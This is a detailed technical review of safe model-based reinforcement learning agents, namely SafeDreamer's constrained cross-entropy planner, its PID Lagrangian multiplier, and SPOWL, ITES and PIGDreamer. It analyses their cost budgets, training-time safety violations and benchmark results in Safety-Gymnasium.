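The planner searches with the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu published in 2018. This method adds a safety test to the kind of sampling search that PlaNet uses.

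### Searching for a single action

With the settings that Huang and colleagues list, each decision takes these steps:

1. Infer the current latent state from the latest image and the agent's memory.
2. Set up a normal distribution over action sequences, with its own mean and standard deviation for each of the next 15 actions.
3. Draw 500 sequences from this distribution, and generate 25 more by letting the policy act inside the model.
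4. Roll out all 525 in the latent space and predict their rewards and costs.
5. Test each sequence for safety and select a small group of the best ones, the elites.
6. Reset the means and standard deviations to those of the elites, and return to step 3 until there have been six rounds.
7. Draw a sequence from the final distribution, execute its first action, and start again from the next image.

The policy in step 3 learns to maximise reward and randomness, with no penalty for cost. Huang and colleagues left out the penalty to keep the search from becoming too cautious. OSRP's safety therefore depends entirely on the search, and a robot that followed the policy alone would drive through hazards whenever doing so increased its reward.

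Step 7 has a weakness, because the executed action comes from a fresh draw that the planner never rolls out or tests. If half the elites pass a vase on the left and half on the right, their mean goes through it. More rounds usually help, since sequences that hit the vase fail the test and the distribution tends to settle on one side, but six rounds may not be enough. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) built a planner called TierCEM on the same method, but it returns the best elite from the last round instead of a fresh draw.

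### Two rules for choosing the elites

If enough sequences pass the safety test, the planner considers only those. OSRP ranks them by predicted reward, and OSRP-Lag ranks them by predicted reward minus the multiplier times long-term cost. If too few pass, both versions rank all 525 sequences only by predicted cost over the 15 steps, lowest first.

The number of safe sequences that counts as "enough" is a setting. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same method with a learned model, and its planner switches to the second rule when there are fewer safe sequences than the required number of elites.

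Here is a small invented case with four sequences, two elites, a cost limit of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5. The projected cost scales the 15-step cost up to a 1,000-step episode:

| Sequence | Cost over 15 steps | Projected episode cost | Reward | Long-term cost | OSRP-Lag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 8.5 |
| B | 0.015 | 1.0 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| C | 0.024 | 1.6 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
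| D | 0.090 | 6.0 | 15 | 12 | fails the test |

Sequence D has the highest reward but fails the safety test. If the planner requires only three safe sequences, OSRP picks B and C, the safe sequences with the highest rewards. OSRP-Lag picks C and A instead, because B runs into a group of hazards after 15 safe steps. If the planner requires four safe sequences, both versions pick A and B, which have the lowest short-term costs, so even OSRP-Lag doesn't account for the later hazards in B.

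### A budget of 0.03

The cost limit applies to a whole episode, but the planner sees only 15 steps. Huang and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that the rest of the episode will go like the rollout. Let $S$ be the summed predicted cost, $H$ the number of steps in the rollout, $L$ the episode length and $d$ the limit. A sequence passes if

$$\frac{S}{H} \, L < d, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad S < \frac{dH}{L}.$$

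With $d = 2$, $H = 15$ and $L = 1000$, the summed cost must be under 0.03. If the predicted cost of a step is the probability of an accident, the planner rejects any sequence with more than about a 3 percent chance of an accident. The algorithm discounts the costs, but at 0.997 per step this changes the sum by about 2 percent.

Action repeat makes this budget ambiguous, because SafeDreamer makes only 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode. If $L$ counts decisions, the budget is $2 \times 15 / 250 = 0.12$. If $L$ stays at 1,000 while $H$ counts decisions, the budget is still 0.03 but covers 60 steps instead of 15, which is equivalent to a limit of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode instead of 2. Huang and colleagues define $L$ only as the episode length, which could mean either.

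The planner's test is stricter than the actual constraint on episode cost. A robot that crosses the edge of one hazard per episode, at a cost of 2, meets the limit. But a rollout that includes the crossing projects to an episode cost of 133, or 33 if $L$ is 250, so the planner rejects it, even though the constraint allows an agent to offset a short period of high cost with low costs later. This probably explains some of SafeDreamer's very low final costs.

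The test would be much weaker at the older limit of 25. With $L = 250$, the budget would be 1.5, so a sequence with one step that is certain to be unsafe would pass.

With a limit of zero, a sequence would pass only if its summed cost were below zero. If predicted costs can't be negative, every sequence fails, so the planner would always rank by lowest cost and ignore reward, and the best plan would usually be to stay put. Small positive limits also cause problems. With a limit of 1 and $L = 1000$, the budget is 0.015, and a cost head that outputs 0.001 on every harmless step uses all of it.

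This matches the results of Huang and colleagues, who set the limit to 2 because OSRP and OSRP-Lag struggled to converge in the available time at limits of 1 or below. BSRP-Lag converged with a limit of zero on some tasks, though it took longer. BSRP-Lag has no pass-or-fail test, so a tiny predicted cost adds only a tiny penalty and the policy can still learn from reward.

The test also assumes that the predicted costs are accurate. Early in training, when the cost head has been trained on few accidents, almost every sequence is likely to pass. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) object to this assumption in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, and their agent, SPOWL, adjusts its threshold as it learns.

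### When the safe plan is to do nothing

A planner that puts safety first can fail to reach its goal. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues built a two-dimensional task in which a lane leads to the goal but runs through a forbidden region. The agent can't reach the goal without leaving the lane or entering the region. In 20 runs with each of two priority orders, the constrained cross-entropy method broke no constraints but never reached the goal. TierCEM, which lets a designer put progress first and then rank the two constraints, reached the goal every time by breaking only the less important one.

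Roldan Sanchez and colleagues note that stalling depends on the agent being able to stop without incurring cost, as it can in this task. Safety-Gymnasium robots can also stop, though a gremlin might still run into them. The benchmark's layouts usually leave a way around the hazards, so complete deadlock should be rare. Milder stalling seems likely on crowded maps, where the planner may wait or take long detours even though its cost limit would allow a short crossing.

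### Costs beyond the fifteenth step

OSRP tests safety by summing the cost model's predictions over the rollout. Huang and colleagues left out the cost critic to avoid its errors. OSRP therefore does not account for hazards beyond the rollout, and neither does the online planner in the LAMBDA ablation.

A better world model wouldn't fix this. Huang and colleagues also ran the constrained cross-entropy method with the true simulator in place of a learned model, using 150 sampled sequences, a horizon of 15, six rounds and no critic. The planner achieved high reward with almost no cost on PointGoal1, but it struggled to stay safe on PointGoal2, which has denser obstacles, and PointButton1, which has moving ones, even though its predictions were perfect. Huang and colleagues blame the short horizon and the missing cost critic. The small number of samples, which they chose because the simulator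 is slow, may also have contributed.

OSRP-Lag adds the critic through the score it gives to safe sequences:

$$\text{score} = J_R - \lambda \, J_C.$$

Here $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the TD($\lambda$) returns for reward and cost, so $J_C$ includes the critic's estimate of cost after the rollout. The short-term test still determines which sequences are eligible, and the multiplier sets how much reward the planner gives up to avoid later danger. Separating the two is sensible because a critic that overestimates cost can change the ranking of the safe sequences but can't make the planner reject them all.

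The cost critic has its own bias, however. In the published algorithm, both critics train on rollouts in which the policy chooses the actions, and in OSRP-Lag that policy ignores cost. The cost critic therefore estimates what would happen if this policy took over after the fifteenth step. But the planner keeps control and would avoid many of the accidents the policy would cause. The estimates should thus be too high near hazards, which makes OSRP-Lag more cautious than the true risk warrants.

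### The PID multiplier

OSRP-Lag sets its multiplier from the cost of each real episode, as Safe SLAC does, so a model that underestimates cost can't directly push the multiplier down. The update rule comes from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the ordinary multiplier is an integral controller, since it adds up past violations, and added two faster terms. With $J$ as the latest episode cost, $J_{\text{prev}}$ as the one before and $d$ as the limit, the rule is

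$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta &= J - d, \qquad \partial = \max(0, \, J - J_{\text{prev}}), \\
I &\leftarrow \max(0, \, I + \Delta), \\
\lambda &= \max(0, \; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial).
\end{aligned}$$

The proportional term $K_P \Delta$ reacts immediately to the current violation and damps oscillations. The derivative term $K_D \partial$ reacts to rising cost, even when the cost is still below the limit. The integral term $K_I I$ is still needed to eliminate steady violations, because it keeps growing while the cost is above the limit.

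SafeDreamer's printed version changes one symbol. Its integral accumulates $\partial$ instead of $\Delta$:

$$I \leftarrow \max(0, \, I + \partial).$$

Since $\partial$ is never negative, this integral can't fall. It also stops growing if the cost stays constant, however high. The table below uses SafeDreamer's coefficients ($K_P = 0.01$, $K_I = 0.1$, $K_D = 0.01$), its limit of 2 and its listed maximum of 0.75 for the multiplier:

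| Episode | Cost | Multiplier, original rule | Multiplier, printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Under the original rule, the multiplier rises during three bad episodes and returns to zero after three good ones. The multiplier in the printed rule does not respond to the continuing violation and never falls back after cost increases. An agent that alternated between zero and one unsafe step per episode would hence push the multiplier to its maximum within about 16 episodes, even though it never broke its limit.

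The printed line is probably a slip, because Huang and colleagues say their update is consistent with the original. But if the code follows the printed line, OSRP-Lag's multiplier would soon become a fixed penalty of 0.75, and any safety benefit would come from the cost critic rather than from adjusting the multiplier. Anyone who reimplements the agent from the paper should use the original rule.

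With these coefficients, even the correct rule barely acts as a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues got their improvements with $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1 and $K_I$ below 0.1, and found that a faster integral term dominated the other terms. SafeDreamer sets $K_I$ to ten times $K_P$, so the multiplier in the table moves almost exactly as a plain Lagrangian multiplier would.

The evidence that PID control reduces violations during training comes from model-free agents, and it is mixed. Stooke and colleagues summed the cost above the limit over each training run, and the proportional term reduced this total on all four tasks they plotted, over a wide range of $K_I$. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, also reports much smaller cost peaks with a PID multiplier than with PPO-Lagrangian. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between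 PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. On its car navigation task, the PID agent had a slightly lower mean episode cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

### Which version was safer

The three versions have different strengths on the camera tasks. On PointButton1, OSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as BSRP-Lag at lower cost. Huang and colleagues attribute this to online planning, which predicts where the gremlins are going as the robot moves.

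BSRP-Lag did better than the online planners on PointPush1, because the planners had trouble finding how to wedge the robot into the box. This is probably because only a few of the possible 15-action sequences line the robot up correctly, and the planner starts its search afresh at each decision. Training a policy instead lets small improvements accumulate over many thousands of updates.

BSRP-Lag also did better on PointGoal2, where OSRP-Lag became too cautious and earned less reward. The cost critic's bias could be one reason. On a crowded map, a policy that ignores cost would hit something on almost any route, so the critic would give every action sequence a high long-term cost.

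The costs during training are more relevant to whether these agents have fewer accidents while they learn. Huang and colleagues report that OSRP-Lag's cost rate over the five tasks was 33.3 percent lower than OSRP's and 30.4 percent lower than BSRP-Lag's. The three versions trained for equally long on each task, so their cost rates are comparable.

These two percentages also allow a comparison that Huang and colleagues don't make. If OSRP-Lag's cost rate is 1, OSRP's is about 1.50 and BSRP-Lag's is about 1.44. Searching at every step with a hard safety test but no long-term cost was therefore no safer during training than using a policy trained in imagination. Planning was safer only when the planner also had the cost critic and the multiplier. A run with the critic and a constant multiplier would show which of the two mattered.

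### What the search costs

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compares planners by roughly estimating their computation as the number of sequences times the number of rounds times the horizon. For SafeDreamer, this gives $525 \times 6 \times 15 = 47{,}250$ world-model evaluations per decision, or nearly 12 million per episode. TD-MPC2, a widely used planning agent without safety constraints, needs 9,216 per decision because it looks only three steps ahead. For each decision, BSRP-Lag just updates its latent state and runs the policy once.

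A graphics card can process the 525 sequences in parallel, but the 15 steps of a rollout and the six rounds must run one after another, so each decision takes 90 sequential model steps. A robot's small onboard computer may be too slow for this. Huang and colleagues cite faster decisions as one reason to let BSRP-Lag's policy act without search.

Fewer evaluations might suffice. Spieler and Behnke's own planner starts from five sequences proposed by a trained policy and improves each with one gradient step through the model, which takes 15 evaluations. It significantly improved on the underlying policy across 24 control tasks. Those tasks had no safety costs, but the result suggests that search can improve a good policy without trying hundreds of random sequences. A safety planner would have to start from a safe policy, which OSRP's is not.

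Search also makes the limit easier to change, because the limit is an input to the test. If an operator tightened it from 2 to 1.5 before a run near people, OSRP would immediately reject more plans, whereas BSRP-Lag's policy would need retraining. The stricter setting would still be only as reliable as the cost model.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an older planner that gives more direct evidence about accidents during learning. The agent planned in Safety Gym with an ensemble of learned models and the same two-case approach, taking the best-rewarded safe sequences or, if none were safe, the lowest-cost ones. It learned the tasks with far fewer violations than the baselines and needed several orders of magnitude less experience than constrained model-free agents. It had no Lagrange multiplier, so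 a learned model and a safety test were enough to reduce violations there. The agent also had no memory, as Latyshev and colleagues point out, so it would struggle with tasks that need one.

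## SPOWL: planning and policy compared at equal training length

SafeDreamer's planner rejects any sequence of actions whose predicted cost is above a fixed budget. SPOWL (Safe Planning and pOlicy Optimization via World model Learning), which Latyshev and colleagues published in 2025, compares each plan with what its trained policy would do instead of with a fixed budget. It uses the plan only if it looks at least as good on both reward and cost.

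Latyshev and colleagues also trained SPOWL, SafeDreamer and several model-free agents for the same 5 million steps with the same kind of input. They published every agent's cost rate. These figures come closest to a matched test of whether agents with latent world models commit fewer violations during training than model-free Lagrangian agents.

### A latent state without a decoder

SPOWL's world model comes from TD-MPC2, a planning agent without safety constraints. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested that agent on 104 control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so unlike the RSSM it never reconstructs its observations. They argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. Their model learns to predict the rewards that follow from a sequence of actions, and SPOWL adds the costs:

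$$\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder:} \quad & z_t = h(s_t) \\
\text{dynamics:} \quad & \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t) \\
\text{single-step predictions:} \quad & \hat r_t = R(z_t, a_t), \quad \hat c_{t,j} = C_j(z_t, a_t) \\
\text{critics:} \quad & Q_j(z_t, a_t), \quad Q^c_j(z_t, a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s_t$ is a vector of sensor readings, and $j$ indexes the networks in an ensemble. SPOWL has five reward critics and five cost critics. The dynamics network predicts one latent state instead of a distribution, so the model can't represent uncertainty about whether a gremlin will go left or right.

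SPOWL also has no memory, because its encoder uses only the current readings. This probably matters little in these tasks, since the lidar covers every direction at once.

The model trains on short stretches of replayed experience. For each step, the loss is

$$L_t = \big\| \hat z_{t+1} - \operatorname{sg}(h(s_{t+1})) \big\|^2 + L_r + L_c + L_Q + L_{Q^c},$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient and the last four terms measure the errors in predicted reward, cost, future reward and future cost. The first term, the consistency loss, compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next real observation. An encoder that mapped every observation to the same vector would make this term zero, but the other networks could then predict nothing useful. The consistency loss therefore makes the latent state predictable, and the other terms keep it informative.

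SPOWL also trains its encoder on errors in predicted future cost. In SafeDreamer, the world model's loss covers cost for only a single step, and the critics train separately. A vase ten steps ahead has no effect on the cost of the current step, but it affects the discounted sum of future costs. SPOWL's training therefore pushes the latent state to represent the vase well before the robot reaches it.

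### Two opposite results on reconstruction

Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL's training loss, with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, to test whether it would help. The agent became no safer and earned significantly less reward, which they attributed to interference between reconstruction and value learning. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch, where a model can improve at its training task, such as reconstructing observations, without becoming more useful for choosing actions.

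In SafeDreamer's ablation, by contrast, cost did not fall without the reconstruction loss. But removing the decoder from SafeDreamer leaves few other signals to shape the latent state, whereas SPOWL without a decoder still has its consistency loss and its critics. The inputs may also matter, because SafeDreamer had to find hazards in camera images, while SPOWL's lidar readings already give the distance to each kind of object.

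*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) supports the explanation based on training signals. In Crafter, a survival game that the agent plays from images, DreamerV3 scored 14.5 percent. Removing reconstruction lowered the score to 3.2 percent, and then adding a loss for predicting the encoder's next output raised it to 16.2 percent. An agent can evidently do without a decoder if another loss gives it enough information about the scene. Crafter has no safety costs, though, and a latent state good enough for collecting reward could still leave out a small hazard. Training SafeDreamer with the same replacement loss would show whether its cost predictions need reconstruction.

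### A safe policy from five cost critics

SPOWL trains its policy with the augmented Lagrangian that LAMBDA introduced to these agents. The limit of 0.1 applies to the discounted sum of future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost at this limit amounts to one unsafe step per 1,000.

To train its policy, SPOWL takes a few steps of real experience, rolls the latent state forward with the recorded actions, and uses the critics at each latent state to improve the policy's choice of action. Because the policy doesn't train on long imagined rollouts, its training is more like Safe SLAC's than LAMBDA's. SPOWL uses imagination mainly for planning.

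SPOWL updates its multiplier using the cost critics' average prediction over replayed states. This kind of update made training unstable in Safe SLAC and DS-SLAC. SPOWL still ended most of its runs with low costs, perhaps because it averages five critics. In the ablations, including more critics in this estimate reduced violations, and a single critic did worse than an ensemble.

The ablations also tested how pessimistic SPOWL's cost estimates should be. Each cost critic learns from a target like Safe SLAC's, which contains the critics' own estimate for the next state. Using the highest of the critics' estimates in this target led to overestimated costs and worse solutions, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations, so SPOWL uses the average. The errors are large because they accumulate. If the highest estimate is always 0.01 above the average, each target passes this error back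 to the previous state, where taking the highest estimate adds another 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total error approaches 1, which is ten times SPOWL's limit.

Using the highest estimate only in the policy's penalty avoids this accumulation. It made the agent safer overall, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced reward without a matching gain in safety. In LAMBDA, by contrast, replacing the highest estimates with averages made the agent less safe and worse at its task. However, LAMBDA's estimates come from different world models, while SPOWL's come from different critics on the same latent states. The LAMBDA ablation also removed optimism about reward.

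### The policy's predicted cost as a threshold

Before each action, SPOWL searches for a three-step plan:

1. Encode the current sensor readings as a latent state.
2. Let the policy generate a set of three-step action sequences in the model, and draw more sequences from a normal distribution.
3. Estimate the reward and cost of every sequence.
4. Average the estimates over the policy's own sequences. These averages become the minimum reward and the maximum cost for a plan.
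5. Keep the sequences that meet both thresholds and select those with the highest reward. If no sequence qualifies, use the policy's sequences.
6. Fit a new normal distribution to the selected sequences and repeat the search.
7. Take a first action from the final selection and compare it with the policy's action.

The cost estimate for a sequence combines three single-step predictions with the cost critics:

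$$J_c = \sum_{i=0}^{2} \gamma_c^i \, \max_j \hat c_{t+i,\,j} \; + \; \gamma_c^3 \; \operatorname{avg}_j Q^c_j(\hat z_{t+3}, a_{t+3}).$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. For each of the next three steps, the planner uses a pessimistic estimate, the ensemble's highest prediction, but for everything after them it uses the critics' average.

Suppose that the policy's sequences have an average predicted reward of 10 and an average predicted cost of 4. Here are three invented alternatives:

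| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | accepted |
| B | 15 | 6 | rejected for its cost |
| C | 9 | 1 | rejected for its reward |

Plan C is much safer than the policy, but the planner rejects it because it would earn slightly less reward. Planning can therefore find improvements that require no trade-off, but only the multiplier in the policy's training gives up reward for safety.

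Plan A passes even though its cost is 30 times SPOWL's limit of 0.1. The threshold is relative, so it's loose while the policy is unsafe and tightens as the policy improves. This lets the agent explore early in training, but leaves the planner with no absolute limit to prevent accidents at that stage.

In step 7, the agent executes the planned action only if

$$\bar Q(z_t, a_{\text{plan}}) \ge \bar Q(z_t, a_\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad \bar Q^c(z_t, a_{\text{plan}}) \le \bar Q^c(z_t, a_\pi),$$

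where $a_\pi$ is the policy's action and the bars here mean averages over the critics. Otherwise it follows the policy. This check works from the current latent state without rolling the model forward, so it gives some protection against errors in the predicted dynamics. It gives little protection against errors in the critics, because the planner and the final check use the same ones.

### What fixed thresholds do

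To test whether the moving threshold helped, Latyshev and colleagues kept SPOWL's world model but replaced the threshold with the constrained cross-entropy method that SafeDreamer uses. They tried two ways of estimating a plan's cost.

One estimate included the cost critics, and the fixed thresholds ranged from 1 to 25. The policy was unsafe at the start of training, so the critics predicted high costs and nearly every plan failed the test. The agent explored little, and its reward began to rise only once the predicted costs dropped below the threshold. It learned almost nothing with the lowest thresholds. Higher thresholds let it learn but sharply increased violations.

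The other estimate added up only the predicted costs of the next three steps, with thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. These agents learned to earn reward faster. Unsafe steps are rare in early data, so the cost model underestimated costs and most plans met the threshold. But looking three steps ahead often reveals a hazard too late. The SPOWL paper estimates that a threshold of 1 over three steps would still permit about 70 unsafe steps in a 200-step episode. Only very small thresholds kept the agent safe, and they greatly reduced its reward.

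The moving threshold balanced reward and safety better than any fixed one in these tests, but the three-step planning horizon put the fixed thresholds at a disadvantage. SafeDreamer's planner predicts 15 steps, so it can detect hazards further ahead without relying on a critic. The results are therefore stronger evidence about three-step planning than about fixed budgets in general.

### Policy only, plan only, or both

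Latyshev and colleagues then compared SPOWL with a version that always follows its policy and one that always follows its plan. Planning did not consistently reduce violations during training.

On PointGoal1, where the dynamics are simple, the planning version quickly learned to earn reward but had a higher cost rate. The paper's explanation is that the cost networks learn slowly from so few unsafe examples. Searching for high reward makes this worse because it tends to select plans whose cost the model underestimates.

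On PointPush1, planning lowered the cost rate, apparently because predicting where the box would go helped the robot avoid dangerous positions. SafeDreamer's online planners had trouble finding the best way to push the box. SPOWL's planner has an easier search because it starts from actions proposed by its trained policy and from the plan it made at the previous step.

On DoggoGoal1, the policy learned much faster than planning, which caught up only near the end of training. Planning had a lower cost rate at first, but only because the four-legged robot couldn't yet control its body well enough to move in any direction.

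Switching between plan and policy worked better than either alone on most tasks, with an especially clear advantage on PointPush1. SPOWL used both regularly, choosing the planned action more than 60 percent of the time. These comparisons also include reward and final cost, so the better combined results don't imply that switching lowered the cost rate on every task.

### Cost rates after 5 million steps

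The main comparison covers seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every agent received vector input, consisting of lidar readings and measurements of the robot's own motion. The figures below are cost rates over 5 million training steps, with the final reward in parentheses:

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | TD-MPC2, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
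| PointGoal1 | 0.0133 (26.9) | 0.0160 (12.0) | 0.0222 (8.5) | 0.0361 (14.5) | 0.0515 (27.5) |
| PointGoal2 | 0.0280 (13.7) | 0.0221 (5.2) | 0.0397 (1.8) | 0.0570 (2.0) | 0.1641 (27.4) |
| PointPush1 | 0.0103 (18.7) | 0.0071 (12.5) | 0.0123 (1.5) | 0.0276 (4.4) | 0.0353 (20.8) |
| PointButton1 | 0.0269 (10.0) | 0.0159 (0.1) | 0.0395 (0.2) | 0.0392 (3.7) | 0.1219 (33.4) |
| CarGoal1 | 0.0113 (31.3) | 0.0127 (6.6) | 0.0214 (3.5) | 0.0345 (18.4) | 0.0563 (34.8) |
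| DoggoGoal1 | 0.0286 (19.0) | 0.0260 (1.1) | 0.0249 (0) | 0.0376 (0) | 0.0659 (27.9) |
| AntGoal1 | 0.0275 (38.9) | 0.0218 (0.2) | 0.0220 (0.2) | 0.0638 (5.1) | 0.0682 (61.0) |

A cost rate of 0.0160 over 5 million steps is 80,000 unsafe steps. That is SafeDreamer's total on PointGoal1, against 111,000 for PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 and 66,500 for SPOWL. (The rates fit episodes of 1,000 steps: unconstrained TD-MPC2 finished PointGoal1 with about 52 unsafe steps per episode, close to 1,000 times its cost rate.)

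On the first five tasks, SafeDreamer's cost rate was 28 to 60 percent lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2, and SPOWL's was 16 to 47 percent lower. All three agents trained for the same number of steps, so shorter training can't explain these differences as it did for MBPPO-Lagrangian. Some of the gaps are uncertain. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's rate on PointButton1 varied by ±0.0142, more than the difference between its rate and SPOWL's.

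Inactivity doesn't explain SPOWL's lower cost rates either. SPOWL earned far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all five tasks, so it must have moved around more, yet it took fewer unsafe steps. SafeDreamer also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on four of the five tasks. On PointButton1, where SafeDreamer had its largest advantage in cost rate, neither SafeDreamer nor PPO-Lagrangian had learned to press the buttons.

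On DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, SafeDreamer and PPO-Lagrangian had similar cost rates, and both failed to learn the task. SPOWL had higher cost rates than either, but it was the only constrained agent that learned to reach its goals well.

### The limit and the replay buffer

Much of the apparent benefit of a world model depends on which PPO-Lagrangian agent it is compared with. Tightening the cost limit from 25 to 2 reduced PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate on six of the seven tasks, including by 39 percent on PointGoal1. SafeDreamer's cost rate on that task was 56 percent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's with a limit of 25, but only 28 percent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's with a limit of 2. The tighter limit therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the 56 percent gap.

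Replay may account for some of the remaining difference. SPOWL and SafeDreamer reuse stored experience, while PPO-Lagrangian collects new data after each round of updates. The comparison also includes CVPO, a model-free agent with a replay buffer and a limit of 25. Its cost rate was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's at the same limit on every task, by 6 to 31 percent. CVPO differs from PPO-Lagrangian in other ways too, but a model-free agent with a replay buffer and a limit of 2 would be a stronger baseline than any in the table.

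### Violations early in the run

The world-model agents did not stay safe throughout training. A limit of 2 unsafe steps per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.002, and the lowest rate in the table is more than three times that.

SPOWL ended training on PointGoal1 with an average of 1.5 unsafe steps per episode. At that rate, its 5,000 training episodes would have contained 7,500 unsafe steps, but they contained 66,500. The other 59,000 must come mostly from before it had learned to be safe. An agent that behaved like unconstrained TD-MPC2 for about 1.2 million steps, then like the finished SPOWL for the rest, would have the same total, though SPOWL's unsafe steps per episode probably fell more gradually. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge early violations as a limitation and say they are working on reducing them.

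The length of the run therefore affects the comparison. An agent that has become safe adds few violations in each further million steps, and a run of five million steps gives SPOWL a long time to benefit from this. PPO-Lagrangian still averaged 13.5 violations per episode at the end. In the LAMBDA experiments, which lasted only 1 or 2 million steps, the model-free agents had slightly lower cost rates on average.

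### Differences from SafeDreamer's own results

SafeDreamer did much worse in this comparison than in the earlier vector experiments by Huang and colleagues, where it beat the model-free agents on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. In this comparison, its final cost on PointGoal1 was 10.3. CPO, an older model-free method with a cost limit of 25, earned 60 percent more reward than SafeDreamer on PointGoal1 and more than three times as much on CarGoal1.

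The two sets of results agree more closely when the baseline has the same limit. Huang and colleagues gave their model-free agents a limit of 2, and in the later tests SafeDreamer also had higher reward and lower final cost than PPO-Lagrangian with that limit. The remaining difference could come from the setup. The original vector experiments used an altered state vector and no learned cost head, so a rerun with standard lidar readings and a learned cost head would be a harder test. If the rerun instead used poorly chosen settings, its cost rates are weak evidence of what SafeDreamer can do.

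SafeDreamer's AntGoal1 entry is unreliable. According to the text of the SPOWL paper, SafeDreamer couldn't begin collecting data on this task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and the Ant's episodes may end sooner, but the results include a reward, a final cost and a cost rate for it. The paper also states that the model-free agents learned DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, but all of them earned a reward of zero on DoggoGoal1 and at most 5.1 on AntGoal1. Neither problem affects the five Point and Car tasks.

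None of these runs used camera images, so they don't show whether a latent model reduces violations when the agent has to find hazards by sight. Extending SPOWL to images looks feasible, because Hansen and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 a small convolutional encoder and it performed about as well as DreamerV3 on ten image-based tasks that had no safety costs. But an encoder without memory would be a serious weakness for a robot whose camera can't see behind it.

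### Imagination with subgoals

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes ITES, an agent with a high-level policy that chooses a nearby subgoal every 10 or 20 steps and a low-level policy that moves the robot towards it. A Lagrange multiplier limits the long-term cost of the subgoals. The low-level policy receives a fixed penalty based on how unsafe the robot's position looks after a random number of imagined steps.

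ITES predicts the robot's measured state directly with an ensemble of eight networks, so it isn't a latent-model agent, but it does provide a comparison between agents with and without imagination. HRAC-LAG uses the same hierarchy with a Lagrange multiplier but has no world model. In a C-shaped maze where a four-legged robot incurs costs near the walls, both agents reached the goal about 90 percent of the time, and ITES reduced cost violations by 42 percent. It isn't clear whether the 42 percent refers to the trained agent or to the whole of training.

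Gorbov and colleagues also measured cost rates during training, but published them only as curves. In an ablation in the same maze, safety terms for the subgoals substantially reduced the cost rate, and adding the imagined checks improved safety further. On PointGoal1, ITES had a higher final cost than PPO-Lagrangian (32.8 against 25.8), but it stayed under its limit of 40 and earned more reward. The SafeDreamer results for PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are identical to those in the SPOWL paper, which shares all three authors, so they don't independently confirm SafeDreamer's weaker performance.

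ITES first trains its world model and cost model on 30,000 random steps. In the maze, the cost model then detected only 20 to 30 percent of hazardous states, so the imagined checks would miss most hazards when the policies began to learn.

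## PIGDreamer and hazards the camera cannot see

SPOWL's lidar covered every direction at once, but a camera shows only what is in front of it and not hidden by something else. LAMBDA, for example, couldn't learn to push a box that filled its view until its designers made the box transparent. *PIGDreamer* (Privileged Information Guided Dreamer; Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares only one author with SafeDreamer, addresses this problem by giving the agent privileged information, which it has only during training. The trained policy acts on camera images alone.

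A Lagrangian agent with a world model limits its predicted cost, which it can estimate only from what it has observed. Suppose a robot has 50 chances per episode to take a shortcut behind a box, there is a vase behind the box one time in ten, hitting a vase costs 1, and the cost limit is 2. If the camera showed the vases, the robot could take the 45 safe shortcuts without incurring any cost. If the camera doesn't show them, all the shortcuts look alike, and an accurate cost model predicts a cost of 0.1 for each. To stay within the limit, the robot can then take only 20 shortcuts, and most of the 30 it gives up are safe.

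The constraint fails if the prediction is also too low. A cost model that has seen few such accidents might predict 0.01 per shortcut. The robot then takes all 50 shortcuts and hits five vases per episode, while its predicted cost is only 0.5. A multiplier updated using costs from real episodes would rise, but it could only discourage shortcuts in general, because the latent state doesn't distinguish safe shortcuts from unsafe ones.

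### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (October 2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguished two versions of this problem. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the robot is violating its constraint now. In a prediction gap, a violation is obvious once it happens, but the earlier observations don't show that it is coming. They tested both with a real robot arm.

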